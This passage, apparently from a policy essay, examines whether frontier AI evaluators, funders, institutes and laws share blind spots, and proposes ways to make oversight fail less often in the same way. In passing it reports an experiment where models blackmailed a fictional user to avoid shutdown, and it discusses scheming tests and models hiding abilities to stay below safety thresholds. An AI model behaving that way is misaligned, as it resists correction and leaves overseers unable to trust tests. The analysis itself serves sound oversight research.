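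Anthropic has separated the METR team embedded there from the rest of METR. According to Clubic, even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. Anthropic also withholds its models' architecture, because evaluators may work for other companies too. These rules protect trade secrets, but they don't make METR's teams independent of each other, because the teams can still share methods and assumptions. The separation also limits what the teams can learn by comparing findings, since a team inside one company can't freely share them with a team inside another.

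METR is a partner of Britain's AI Security Institute, which helps to fund it, and advises the EU's AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI, according to METR. If METR's approach to that risk is flawed, the evaluator, the institute and the regulator could all make the same mistake.

The British and American government institutes jointly tested an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, as FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reported. The next year, the American institute chose Scale AI as an outside evaluator. This would let developers test a model once and share the results with institutes around the world, according to Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*. Sharing results saves money, but it means that several institutes may rely on a single test.

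### A small pool of experts

Senior staff have moved between developers, evaluators, funders and government institutes. The American institute in the table is the AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI.

| Person | Earlier position | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Beth Barnes | Researcher at OpenAI | Founder of METR |
| Paul Christiano | Researcher at OpenAI | Head of AI safety at the American institute |
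| Geoffrey Irving | Researcher at OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Chief scientist of the British institute |
| Jade Leung | Governance specialist at OpenAI | Chief technology officer of the British institute |
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director of the American institute | Anthropic |
| Holden Karnofsky | Co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy | Anthropic |
| Ajeya Cotra | Open Philanthropy | METR |
| Ryan Greenblatt | Redwood Research | METR |

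METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI. Cotra and Greenblatt investigated the Hugging Face attack together while working for different organisations, and now work for the same one. These are prominent examples, and nobody seems to have published a systematic count. A fair count would include the many staff who have never worked for a developer.

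Some overlap is hard to avoid because frontier models are new and much of the experience of training and testing them comes from the companies that build them. Huo quotes an estimate that only a few dozen evaluation organisations exist worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on both nuclear safety and AI evaluation, told Huo that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers. Barnes has written that METR needs to hire people who might otherwise work at frontier developers, because the companies' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they train their models.

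A developer's former employees may understand its weak points, but they may also hold shares in it. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) notes that they often can't sell those shares for some time, and warns that assessors may hope for jobs at the companies they assess. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which could reduce both problems if the rules are strict enough.

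Personal ties are harder to regulate. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some developers' staff, and that some people who worked on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. Disclosing these ties lets readers take them into account but doesn't remove them.

Evaluators who once worked for an AI company don't necessarily favor it, however. Barnes told TIME in *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* that she had been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees and thought she could press for safety more effectively from outside. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, told Huo that the companies can almost dictate terms to their evaluators.

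### Who pays

METR takes no payment from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, or gifts made at their direction, according to METR's *Why donate?*. Its supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), several foundations and the British institute. Having several donors makes METR less likely to depend on any one of them.

Some of METR's donors have ties to an AI developer. Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped create Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* lists him as the source of a 2025 grant to METR of $548,000, including matching funds. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The ties exist, but it is unclear which way they would bias METR.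 Tallinn profits if Anthropic does well, yet he has campaigned for years about the dangers of AI and signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, funds much of the rest of the field. Most of its money has come from Cari Tuna and her husband, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who was also an early investor in Anthropic. It gave $36 million to Redwood Research, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Based on the amounts in Epoch AI's *Funders*, it also gave about $26 million in 2026 to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and tests models' mathematical ability. METR doesn't name Coefficient Giving among its supporters, though its list is incomplete.

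A large funder could cause the organisations it supports to fail together without asking for a favourable result. If it thinks one danger matters more than another, several of them may study the first and neglect the second. They could also all lose funding at once. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* calls the funder Coefficient Giving "a favorite of Anthropic executives" and predicts that it will channel much of the new wealth from Anthropic's and OpenAI's planned stock market listings. If an evaluator's findings then lowered a developer's share price, they might also reduce the donations available to that evaluator and to others.

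Developers also support the training of researchers. MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, received access to OpenAI products worth an estimated $120,000 in March 2026, according to MATS's *Financial Transparency*. The gift is small, and shared mentors probably influence researchers' thinking more than free software does.

### Evaluators with other business

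Anthropic requires that evaluators hold no shares in it and don't depend on it financially, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Its arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is in tension with that rule, because Anthropic pays for the work directly and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. Anthropic says that in the long run the money should come from governments or a pooled fund.

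Accenture also helps businesses adopt Anthropic's products, so a damaging evaluation could hurt its sales. On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter calling for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. One of their conditions was that an evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with frontier developers, and Accenture doesn't appear to meet it.

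Koivula and Tlaie compare such conflicts to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. Andersen failed to act on signs of fraud, and Enron collapsed in 2001. Accenture began as Andersen's consulting arm but separated from it before Enron failed. The comparison shows why consulting income matters, but Accenture has not yet published an assessment of Anthropic that could be called lenient.

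Accenture's evaluators come from Faculty, a British AI company that Accenture bought this year. The Guardian reported in 2025 that Faculty had also tested models for Britain's AI Security Institute. Accenture plans to work with other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. It could become a second evaluator, alongside METR, that works across companies. The field would then depend less on METR, but Accenture's blind spots would affect evaluations at more companies.

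Anthropic is also in early talks with Hugging Face. After the July attack, Hugging Face knows better than most what badly controlled agents can do. But Nvidia agreed in September to buy it. Nvidia has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and it sells chips to frontier developers, so it might sell fewer if they slowed down. Scale AI has a more direct tie to a developer, since Meta bought 49% of it in 2025. CAISI nevertheless developed its new chemistry questions with Scale. Meta's stake is a good reason for someone else to check those questions, though it doesn't make them wrong.

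Apollo Research is examining whether OpenAI's training encourages models to subvert their controls. It had previously worked with OpenAI to test training methods meant to prevent scheming, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The earlier work gives Apollo a head start, but if it relied on a mistaken idea of what scheming looks like, the same mistake could affect the current assessment.

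### Shared beliefs

People can share assumptions without sharing an employer or a donor. Peter Haas's *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992) describes epistemic communities, which are networks of recognised experts who influence governments. Their members share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and policies they want to promote, but may come from different professions and countries.

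Haas had earlier studied efforts to clean up the Mediterranean and found that governments supported the joint plan more strongly where marine scientists and their allies had gained influence. The experts' agreement helped rival countries cooperate. But if the experts had been wrong about the main source of pollution, several governments could have made the same mistake.

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to AI in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They argued that people interested in effective altruism, which looks for the most effective ways to do good, had joined with people worried about human extinction and the distant future. Online forums and career advice brought in newcomers. Forecasts, research and prize competitions helped establish which questions mattered and what counted as a good answer. Members went on to work in companies, universities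 and policy organisations. The study explains how overseers in different institutions could come to think alike, but it doesn't measure whether they miss the same dangers.

Critics say that these shared assumptions draw attention to catastrophes and away from harms that people already suffer. In *AI Safety on Whose Terms?*, Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson (2023) argued that safety requires expertise about society as well as narrow technical work. The tests that METR and the government institutes publish do concentrate on hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control. But the community isn't the only cause of this focus. When Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name in 2025, the government announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

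Other critics think evaluators are too close to developers. Torchbearer Community's *Evaluating AI capabilities* argues that the two groups' people and culture are intertwined, and that even a trustworthy warning achieves little if nobody has to act on it. Sacks also distrusts the evaluators' ties, but has accused researchers of exaggerating the danger as well.

Members of the community also criticise one another in public. In July 2025 researchers at the British institute published a report on tests for scheming. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, many such tests relied on anecdotes, had no control conditions, and led researchers to exaggerated conclusions. The report compared the tests to 1970s studies that credited chimpanzees with using sign language. Its lead author, Christopher Summerfield, is a cognitive neuroscientist, and knowing another field's mistakes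 may have helped him and his colleagues see the flaws.

One of the disputed tests was Anthropic's experiment in which models blackmailed a fictional user to avoid being shut down. The researchers had deliberately removed the models' other options. Aengus Lynch, who led the study, defended it as a demonstration of what the risks look like. The dispute shows that common training doesn't prevent open disagreement, but also that a whole field can use weak methods for some time before a member objects.

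METR has likewise pointed out weak evidence from a company it works with. In its review of an Anthropic report on automating research, METR noted that Anthropic's conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff.

### The same dangers, not the same friends

Evaluators who share the same training can also share the skill it gives them. Suppose two evaluators from the AI safety community each miss 5% of dangerous models, and always the same ones, while two outsiders each miss 30%. The outsiders' failures are independent of each other and of the insiders' failures.

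| Pair of evaluators | Dangerous models that both miss |
|---|---|
| Two insiders | 5% |
| Two outsiders | 9% |
| One insider and one outsider | 1.5% |

Replacing one insider with an outsider would cut the shared misses by more than two thirds, but replacing both would make oversight worse, even though the outsiders fail independently. The figures are invented, but they show why a government might want a second evaluator with a different background, even a less skilled one.

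The record of separate verdicts needed to estimate the beta factor would also help show whether shared ties do harm. Some dangers are hard for every overseer to catch, so an investigator would have to compare pairs of overseers that share staff, funders or training with pairs that don't, using the same dangers for both.

Suppose every overseer misses 10% of the dangers. If both overseers in a connected pair miss the same 4% of dangers, and both in an unconnected pair miss the same 2%, the correlation between their misses is about 0.33 for connected pairs and 0.11 for unconnected pairs. A gap of that size on a large enough set of dangers would be good evidence that the ties matter. If the correlation were 0.33 for both groups, the cause would more likely be the difficulty of the cases or something all the overseers shared, such as Irregular's faulty test set-up.

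## How AI oversight rules come to resemble one another

Two overseers with no staff or funders in common can still miss the same danger if both follow rules that leave it out. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell described how organisations in a new field grow more alike even as each tries to change. They called this institutional isomorphism and traced it to three kinds of pressure. Laws and funders can force organisations to conform. Organisations that don't know what works copy one another. And professionals with the same training bring the same ideas to different employers.

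*Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* (Harrison, 2024) recounts how DiMaggio and Powell had watched this happen at WNET, a public television station in New York. The station had lost government money and could not risk upsetting its critics in Washington. Consultants, who were promoting a few favourite models around the country, advised it to replace its many autonomous departments with a more top-down structure, and it ended up looking like any other broadcaster.

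Each of these pressures appears in AI oversight. For example, OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy both California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, so the law shaped that document directly.

Imitation is harder to prove, but some companies' policies share unusual phrases. A model reaches OpenAI's highest threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it could help an expert develop a "highly dangerous novel threat vector". Microsoft's highest level refers to an expert developing a "highly dangerous novel threat", according to the excerpts in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). One company may have copied the other, or both may have consulted the same people.

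METR is an example of professional influence. It proposed this type of policy in 2023, and OpenAI credits that proposal in its framework. METR has also written two sample policies and offers to help companies with theirs, according to its *Published company policies*. It calls the samples illustrations rather than recommendations, but a company with few safety staff would probably start from them.

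### How capability thresholds spread

A capability threshold is a dangerous ability that a model might have, and the developer commits to stronger safeguards once a model has it. For example, one of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI has two levels. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development.

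Anthropic published the first frontier AI safety policy in September 2023, and OpenAI (2023) followed in December. Google DeepMind had a policy by May 2024, when sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to adopt similar measures, according to METR's first comparison of the policies, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). The oldest policy was then eight months old, so nobody could have known how well the approach worked. This fits DiMaggio and Powell's expectation that organizations imitate each other more when the technology is uncertain. But some companies may have adopted thresholds because they thought them sensible, or because they hoped a voluntary promise would head off stricter laws.

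The idea then moved into law. Under the EU Code, which signatories have had to follow since August 2025, a developer must define measurable tiers of risk based on a model's capabilities. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached, so a developer whose model reaches the top tier has to add a higher one.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is less demanding. A large developer must publish how it sets and assesses its thresholds, but it chooses the thresholds itself. The state can fine a developer that breaches its own policy. The threat of fines makes developers' promises more credible, but it also gives developers a reason to promise less.

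New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, with amendments that brought it closer to SB 53, according to Gluck (2026) in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to METR (2026), it requires more detailed policies than California's law and faster reporting of most serious incidents, within 72 hours, but is otherwise quite similar.

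An earlier version of the RAISE Act would have stopped developers from deploying high-risk models, but legislators removed that provision. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks, suggests that California's mild law had a "lock-in effect". Once it was settled, the bills in New York and Massachusetts quickly became more like it. CSIS also points out that largely the same companies, and some of the same experts, had a say in both the American and the European rules. The laws may therefore resemble company policies partly because the companies helped shape them.

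### What the company policies share

By December 2025 twelve companies had published safety policies. METR counted how many included each element:

| Element | Policies (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for released models | 12 |
| Some form of internal or external accountability | 12 |
| Protection against theft of the model | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for not releasing a model | 9 |
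| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests meant to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Magic's and xAI's policies had thresholds but no commitment to bring out a model's full abilities in tests. This is a serious gap, because a developer that tests too weakly may wrongly conclude that its model is below the threshold. METR's table records what companies promised, not whether they followed through.

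Some of these promises have already changed. METR counted version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy but now lists version 3.1 in its index. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its main policy, the Preparedness Framework, because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that mostly dated from 2023 (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described new requirements, including safety cases and stronger evidence during training that a model behaves as intended. Safety cases may be the next idea to spread from one developer to another.

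### Dangers inside and outside the template

The table compares the risks in METR's summaries of the twelve company policies with those in the laws. The RAISE Act covers the same risks as SB 53.

| Danger | Company policies (of 12) | SB 53 and RAISE | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | 11 | Yes | Yes |
| Hacking | 11 | Yes, if the AI acts autonomously | Yes |
| Automated AI research | 6 | Not listed separately | Not listed separately |
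| Loss of control | 4 or 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulation or persuasion | 2 | No | Yes |
| Unlawful discrimination | 2 | No | Only through broader duties on fundamental rights |

Weapons and hacking are clearly the core risks that the companies' lists share. Only half the companies list automated AI research, fewer than its prominence in the debate suggests. The number that list loss of control depends on whether Microsoft's "advanced autonomy" category counts.

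OpenAI's treatment of persuasion shows how a danger can drop out of the template. Its 2023 policy tracked persuasion, and the highest level was a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) limits tracking to dangers that are plausible, measurable, severe and new, and whose harm would be either sudden or irreversible. An epidemic fits those criteria better than a gradual loss of trust in elections does. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but did not think this relieved OpenAI of responsibility.

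The EU Code requires developers to assess harmful manipulation, which California's law doesn't mention. This difference led OpenAI to cover the danger again in its *Frontier Governance Framework* after having dropped it. But the coverage is thin. OpenAI sets out three tiers each for hacking, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach "exploratory" and expects to rely more on monitoring after release than on tests beforehand.

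The American laws also leave out harm that builds up slowly. They apply to risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI's framework specifies that the harm must come from a single incident. If a chatbot's bad medical advice killed 500 people one at a time, the deaths would not meet that test. The EU doesn't have this gap, because a developer that has signed the Code must report even one death within ten days.

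A danger missing from these documents may still have an overseer. Discrimination and privacy, for example, have had their own laws and regulators for years. Records of past incidents are the place to check whether such separate rules catch what others miss.

### 480 incidents under three sets of rules

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, compared 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 in a public database of AI failures with three sets of rules: the EU's AI Act, the EU's data protection law (the GDPR), and a voluntary risk management framework from the US standards agency, NIST. They flagged an incident under a set of rules if the organisation responsible had not done what those rules expected. An automated search for keywords, such as those about recalls or notifications, helped them judge this.

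The study flagged only 47 incidents, or 9.8%, under two or more sets of rules. For each pair of rule sets, incidents flagged under both made up 2.2% to 11.3% of those flagged under at least one.

These figures might mean that the three sets of rules cover different problems and so aren't copies of one another, which would ease worries about shared blind spots. They might also mean that few incidents get a second check, because a problem that shows up under one set of rules usually doesn't show up under another. Mumtaz and colleagues see some truth in both readings, and conclude that having several frameworks doesn't automatically mean one will catch what another misses.

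The low overlap is weaker evidence for either reading than it seems. The GDPR applied to 219 of the incidents, but public information was too sparse to judge 92% of those, and the researchers flagged only about nine. They flagged about 370 under the AI Act. Even if all nine GDPR cases were among the 370, the overlap would be 9/370, or 2.4%. If the researchers calculated overlap across the whole sample, their minimum of 2.2% implies that at least eight of the nine were flagged under both laws. In that case, the GDPR flagged almost no incidents in this sample that the AI Act did not, even though a low overlap seems to suggest that the two laws catch different incidents.

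A flag often means only that the researchers found no public evidence of compliance. It doesn't mean that a regulator examined the incident, and many of the incidents happened before the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. The study left out deliberate misuse, so it has little to do with weapons or hacking, and it didn't cover SB 53, the RAISE Act or company policies.

Its figures on who noticed the problems are more useful. Internal monitoring detected only 24 of the 480 incidents. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and court cases revealed the other 95%. Companies probably detect a larger share than this, since a public database will miss many problems that they find and fix quietly. But many of the people who noticed these failures were not following a safety framework, which may partly explain why they noticed them.

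### When similar rules help

Similar rules make results easier to compare. If every developer used the same threshold for biological weapons, a regulator could see at once which models had crossed it. The current thresholds are similar in form but differ in detail. OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind asks whether it would help people with low to medium resources cause more harm "at severe scale". A model could cross one threshold but not the other, so the policies might be better if they were more alike on this point.

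Common rules also take less work to follow. OpenAI can use one document for California and the EU, which leaves its staff more time for testing. And a law based on common practice sets a minimum standard for developers that would rather not have a safety policy.

CSIS describes the most widely accepted measures as the "minimum common denominator", so it matters whether governments can still go further, as New York did with its 72-hour deadline. A draft federal bill from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would impose much the same duties as the state laws but would override state laws on AI development for three years. During that time, no state could add its own rules on AI development to cover a danger that the federal rules had missed.

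Oversight bodies are most likely to miss the same dangers when their rules have the same trigger. Most of the duties in California, New York and Illinois apply only to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A company with $400 million in revenue and a very dangerous model would escape most of the requirements in all three states. The EU's computing threshold is ten times lower, with no revenue test, and its AI Office can also designate models below the threshold.

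Nearly all the policies with thresholds also use tests of what a model can do as a trigger. If a model hides an ability, it may stay below the threshold in every policy, and no developer or regulator will then ask for the matching safeguards. Bank rules under Basel II had a similar weakness because many supervisors relied on the same kinds of risk estimate. A model's willingness to deceive may not trigger safeguards either. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, pointed out that only the hacking category triggered safeguards against a model that pursues the wrong aims, so a deceptive model that seemed to be a poor hacker would not have triggered them.

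The EU Code allows but doesn't require developers to define tiers by what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. OpenAI now monitors all internal uses in which a frontier model has access to tools, whether or not the model has crossed a threshold. This monitoring might therefore catch a model that hid its abilities during tests.

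## Ways to make AI overseers less likely to fail together

OpenAI's monitoring of internal use relies on different evidence than its capability tests do. Some researchers think such differences matter more than the number of overseers. Ghanem and Al-Bander use the beta factor to argue this. In their model, one auditor with none of a system's weaknesses can catch more than any number of auditors who share them.

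The table uses the earlier example of four overseers, with a miss rate of one in ten and a beta factor of 0.1. It shows how many dangerous models out of 100,000 would get past all four.

| Arrangement | Dangerous models that all miss |
|---|---|
| Four overseers | 1,007 |
| Add a fifth that shares their weakness | 1,001 |
| Keep four, but halve the beta factor to 0.05 | 508 |
| Add a fifth with separate evidence that misses half of dangerous models | 503 |
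| Add a fifth with separate evidence that misses one in ten | 101 |

Halving the beta factor prevents more than 80 times as many misses as adding a fifth overseer with the same weakness. If both cost the same, adding that overseer would be the better choice only if the beta factor were already below about 0.002, which is less than half the lowest value in the engineers' checklist. But an additional overseer with its own evidence is well worth adding, even if it misses half the dangerous models.

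These figures assume that the overseers miss the same models because of a shared cause. But the overseers may instead find the same models hard, and Ghanem and Al-Bander show that comparing overseers in pairs can't reveal which explanation is right. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of faults, and any two both miss 4.9%. All nine reviewers in a group would miss 4.6% of faults if a shared cause is responsible, but only 0.9% if the faults vary gradually in difficulty, so extra reviewers are much more useful in the second case. At least three reviewers must examine the same faults to tell the two explanations apart.

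The value of any design therefore depends on which shared cause of failure it removes, how strong the evidence for it is, what it costs, and whether it gives the overseers something new in common.

### Who picks and pays the auditor

A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can replace one who reports bad news. If every auditor faces that pressure, they may all be too lenient at once. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a remedy in Gujarat, India, where many polluting plants must hire a private firm to audit them every year.

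Gujarat's rules already included safeguards. The regulator could strip dishonest auditors of their certificates, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. But plants that reported a payment had paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $510) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors probably never took all the measurements.

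The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat during 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly selected 233 for a new system, while the rest continued to hire their own auditors. The new system had four features:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Technical experts, mostly from engineering colleges and similar institutions, repeated a random 20% of the auditors' visits, usually within days.
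- In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees and the least accurate 35,000.

Under the old system, 73% of auditors' readings for particulates, a form of air pollution, fell just below the legal limit. In re-checks, only 19% of readings fell in that range, and the true levels were generally higher. Under the new system, auditors' reports were still too favourable, but much less so, with 39% of readings just below the limit compared with 14% in the re-checks.

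Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured biochemical oxygen demand, an indicator of organic waste in water. It averaged about 150 milligrams per litre at these plants, half the level at the others. Particulates averaged below 200 parts per million, compared with above 250 at the other plants. The limit was 150.

A second part of the experiment increased government inspections at randomly chosen plants from about 1.4 to 3.1 a year. The regulator cited these plants more than twice as often, but in a preliminary analysis the estimated fall in pollution was about half that from the new audit system, and too uncertain to distinguish from zero. This suggests that extra inspections achieve less than better incentives for auditors, but doesn't prove it, because inspectors and auditors did different jobs.

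The experiment also can't show which part of the new audit system mattered most, because random assignment, central payment, re-checks and higher pay for auditors were all introduced together. Honest audits and re-checks cost about $580 more per plant per year. Duflo and colleagues valued the reduction in pollution at roughly $7,275 per plant, but called their estimates of costs and benefits tentative.

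AI evaluators face similar pressure, since a developer can refuse to invite a critic back. But Gujarat's auditors could measure pollution and often chose not to report it honestly, whereas an AI evaluator may miss a hidden ability despite trying to find it. Paying evaluators from a central pool wouldn't help with that. Gujarat's regulator could also close a plant, so the audit reports could have consequences. Duflo and colleagues expected their reform to matter less for large non-profit auditors with reputations to protect. By that reasoning, the reform would change less at METR, which takes no payment from developers, than at a consulting firm that does.

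Re-checks are harder to copy for AI, because no instrument can measure how dangerous a model is. Duflo and colleagues mention the economist David Rahman's idea of an employer putting an extra $20 in the till to see whether the cashier reports it. They thought it impractical to make plants pollute more as a test. With AI, a regulator could more easily give evaluators a model with a deliberately hidden ability and see who finds it. This would test skill as well as honesty, but only for the kinds of danger someone had thought to hide.

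*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists several alternatives to developers paying their auditors directly, including an industry levy, a fund run by a regulator, and payment by insurers. An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, but it may care little about losses far above its policy limit. Whoever runs a central fund could underfund every auditor at once or favour those who share their priorities. Brundage and colleagues recommend no particular model because there is little evidence, but they wanted progress by the end of 2026. Anthropic's direct payments to Accenture suggest that direct payment by developers persists.

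### Separate evidence and different methods

Most of the other designs try to make overseers differ in what they see or how they reach a verdict, and do not address payment.

| Design | Shared cause it addresses | Main cost | New shared cause it could create |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate evidence | Faulty or selective data from the developer | Access, staff and computing | Monitoring tools that everyone reads from |
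| Different methods | A test that fails on the same cases for everyone | Building more tests | One small group designs all the methods |
| Verdicts recorded before sharing | Copying | A short delay | Very little |
| Published dissent | Pressure to agree | Possible leaks and confusion | Later overseers copy the side that looks stronger |
| Rotation | Familiarity with one company | Lost knowledge | New auditors rely on their predecessors' files |
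| Register of dependencies | Links that nobody has noticed | Paperwork, and a guide for attackers | Everyone trusts the same incomplete list |

Giving overseers separate evidence has the best record, as in the FDA's review of rimonabant and the UN inspections in Iraq. These successes were picked out after the fact, and nobody has counted how often a second look at raw evidence finds nothing, but both cases fit the theory well.

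Brundage and colleagues describe how auditors could get such evidence from an AI company. Auditors would sample the company's logs at random instead of accepting ones it selects, and run tests where it can't watch or influence them. Tracking how the company uses its computers could reveal models it hasn't mentioned. Staff would have protected ways to report withheld information, perhaps with a reward. Auditors would also count an unjustified refusal of access against the company. OpenAI's current agreement with Apollo gives staff little such protection. Regulators can also use incident reports, but companies write those too.

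Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels, by how much confidence they justify. The lowest level is the best current practice, which still relies heavily on what the company says. They recommend that level for frontier AI generally and the second for the leading companies. The second level requires more confidential information and an examination of the whole organisation. They don't think the top two levels are feasible yet. At the highest, an auditor could rule out any serious deception by the company.

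Different methods can help with hard cases, as Littlewood and Miller's model showed. For AI, one evaluator might test a model's behaviour while another examines its internal workings and a third searches records of real use. A simple program that checks a record against fixed rules is also usefully different from an AI judge. Common standards tend to reduce this variety. Brundage and colleagues want every audit to follow a standard process, which makes results easier to compare, but would let auditors choose their own tests. That seems sensible, provided auditors can also choose which dangers to look for.

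### A grade for an auditor's independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander's protocol scores an audit of an AI agent from 0 to 3 on each of three questions:

- **Who controls the auditor?** An agent that reviews itself scores 0. An auditor whom a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access, scores 3.
- **What technology do they share?** An auditor using the same model and tools as the system under audit scores 0. One that shares no trained component with it, and uses a separate route to the data, scores 3.
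- **Who could have altered the evidence?** The agent's own account scores 0. Records that even the company running the model couldn't have fabricated score 3.

The overall grade is the lowest score. A regulator's auditor who used the developer's model to check the agent's own account of its actions would therefore get 0, even with full legal authority. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack would probably also get 0 for the part of their analysis that GPT-5.6 Sol did, since Sol was one of the models behind the attack. They would score higher on anything they checked by hand.

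Ghanem and Al-Bander compare two auditors using values they chose, such as a 60% chance that an internal team reports what it finds. An outside firm that uses the same family of models as the system it audits finds and reports, in the worst case, only 8.9% of the faults that the system itself missed. An internal team with different technology and tamper-proof records finds and reports 51.6%. Ghanem and Al-Bander don't present these figures as measurements, but if they are roughly right, a company could gain more by changing the auditor's tools than by hiring an outsider.

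The overall grade can also mislead because it is the lowest of the three scores, so the separate scores are more informative. The internal team falls short of the protocol's suggested minimum for high-risk systems because of who controls it, yet it outperforms an audit that only just meets that minimum.

An auditor could get perfect scores without having seen everything. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a monitoring service that had to exclude 82 web addresses because it might have read only part of each page. A digital signature on that service's record would prove that nobody had altered it, but not that it was complete. Their protocol therefore requires each important record to state what it covers and what it leaves out. This rule would have been useful for the first batch of records that OpenAI supplied on the Hugging Face attack, which was selective.

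### Recording, publishing and rotating

Overseers can't set off a cascade if they record their verdicts before seeing one another's. A neutral body could keep the verdicts sealed until every evaluator had finished. The evidence for this comes mainly from theory and laboratory games, but sealing verdicts is so easy that the limited evidence is hardly a reason not to do it. Evaluators should also record their verdicts before the developer comments on a draft. Companies need a chance to correct factual errors, and comparing the sealed verdict with the final one would show whether their comments changed anything else.

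Publishing dissents would then let outsiders see how the verdicts differed. Readers also need to know each side's reasons and expertise, as the dispute over Iraq's aluminium tubes showed.

In September, more than 100 researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter asks companies to embed several evaluation organisations and encourage them to share how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of the company's employees. Evaluators would keep full editorial control and could speak directly to the company's board. The letter also calls for access like that of highly privileged employees, protection from retaliation, and funding that would continue after an unflattering report.

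These conditions would remove some causes of shared leniency. But a company could satisfy the letter's call for several evaluators "across a range of priority risk areas" with one evaluator for hacking, another for biology and a third for deception. None would check another's work. OpenAI's four assessors already have largely separate assignments. A stronger condition would require two evaluators to examine each of the worst dangers, using different methods. The letter also doesn't call for verdicts in advance or for barring companies from choosing their evaluators.

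The Forum could itself lead evaluators to make the same mistakes. METR and Transluce, two of OpenAI's assessors, are founding members, and the letter promotes the Forum's own standard for evaluations. If that standard left out an important safeguard, several evaluators could leave it out too.

Rotation has weaker support. Gujarat's three-year limit didn't keep its auditors honest, probably because the next auditor also wanted the plant's business. Alternating bank examiners even let lenient examiners undo the work of strict ones. There are so few AI evaluators that a developer would soon return to its first one. Rules for staff who move between developers and auditors look more promising. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for moves in either direction. Where waiting periods would exclude too many experts, recent employees could do narrow technical work without leading the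 audit.

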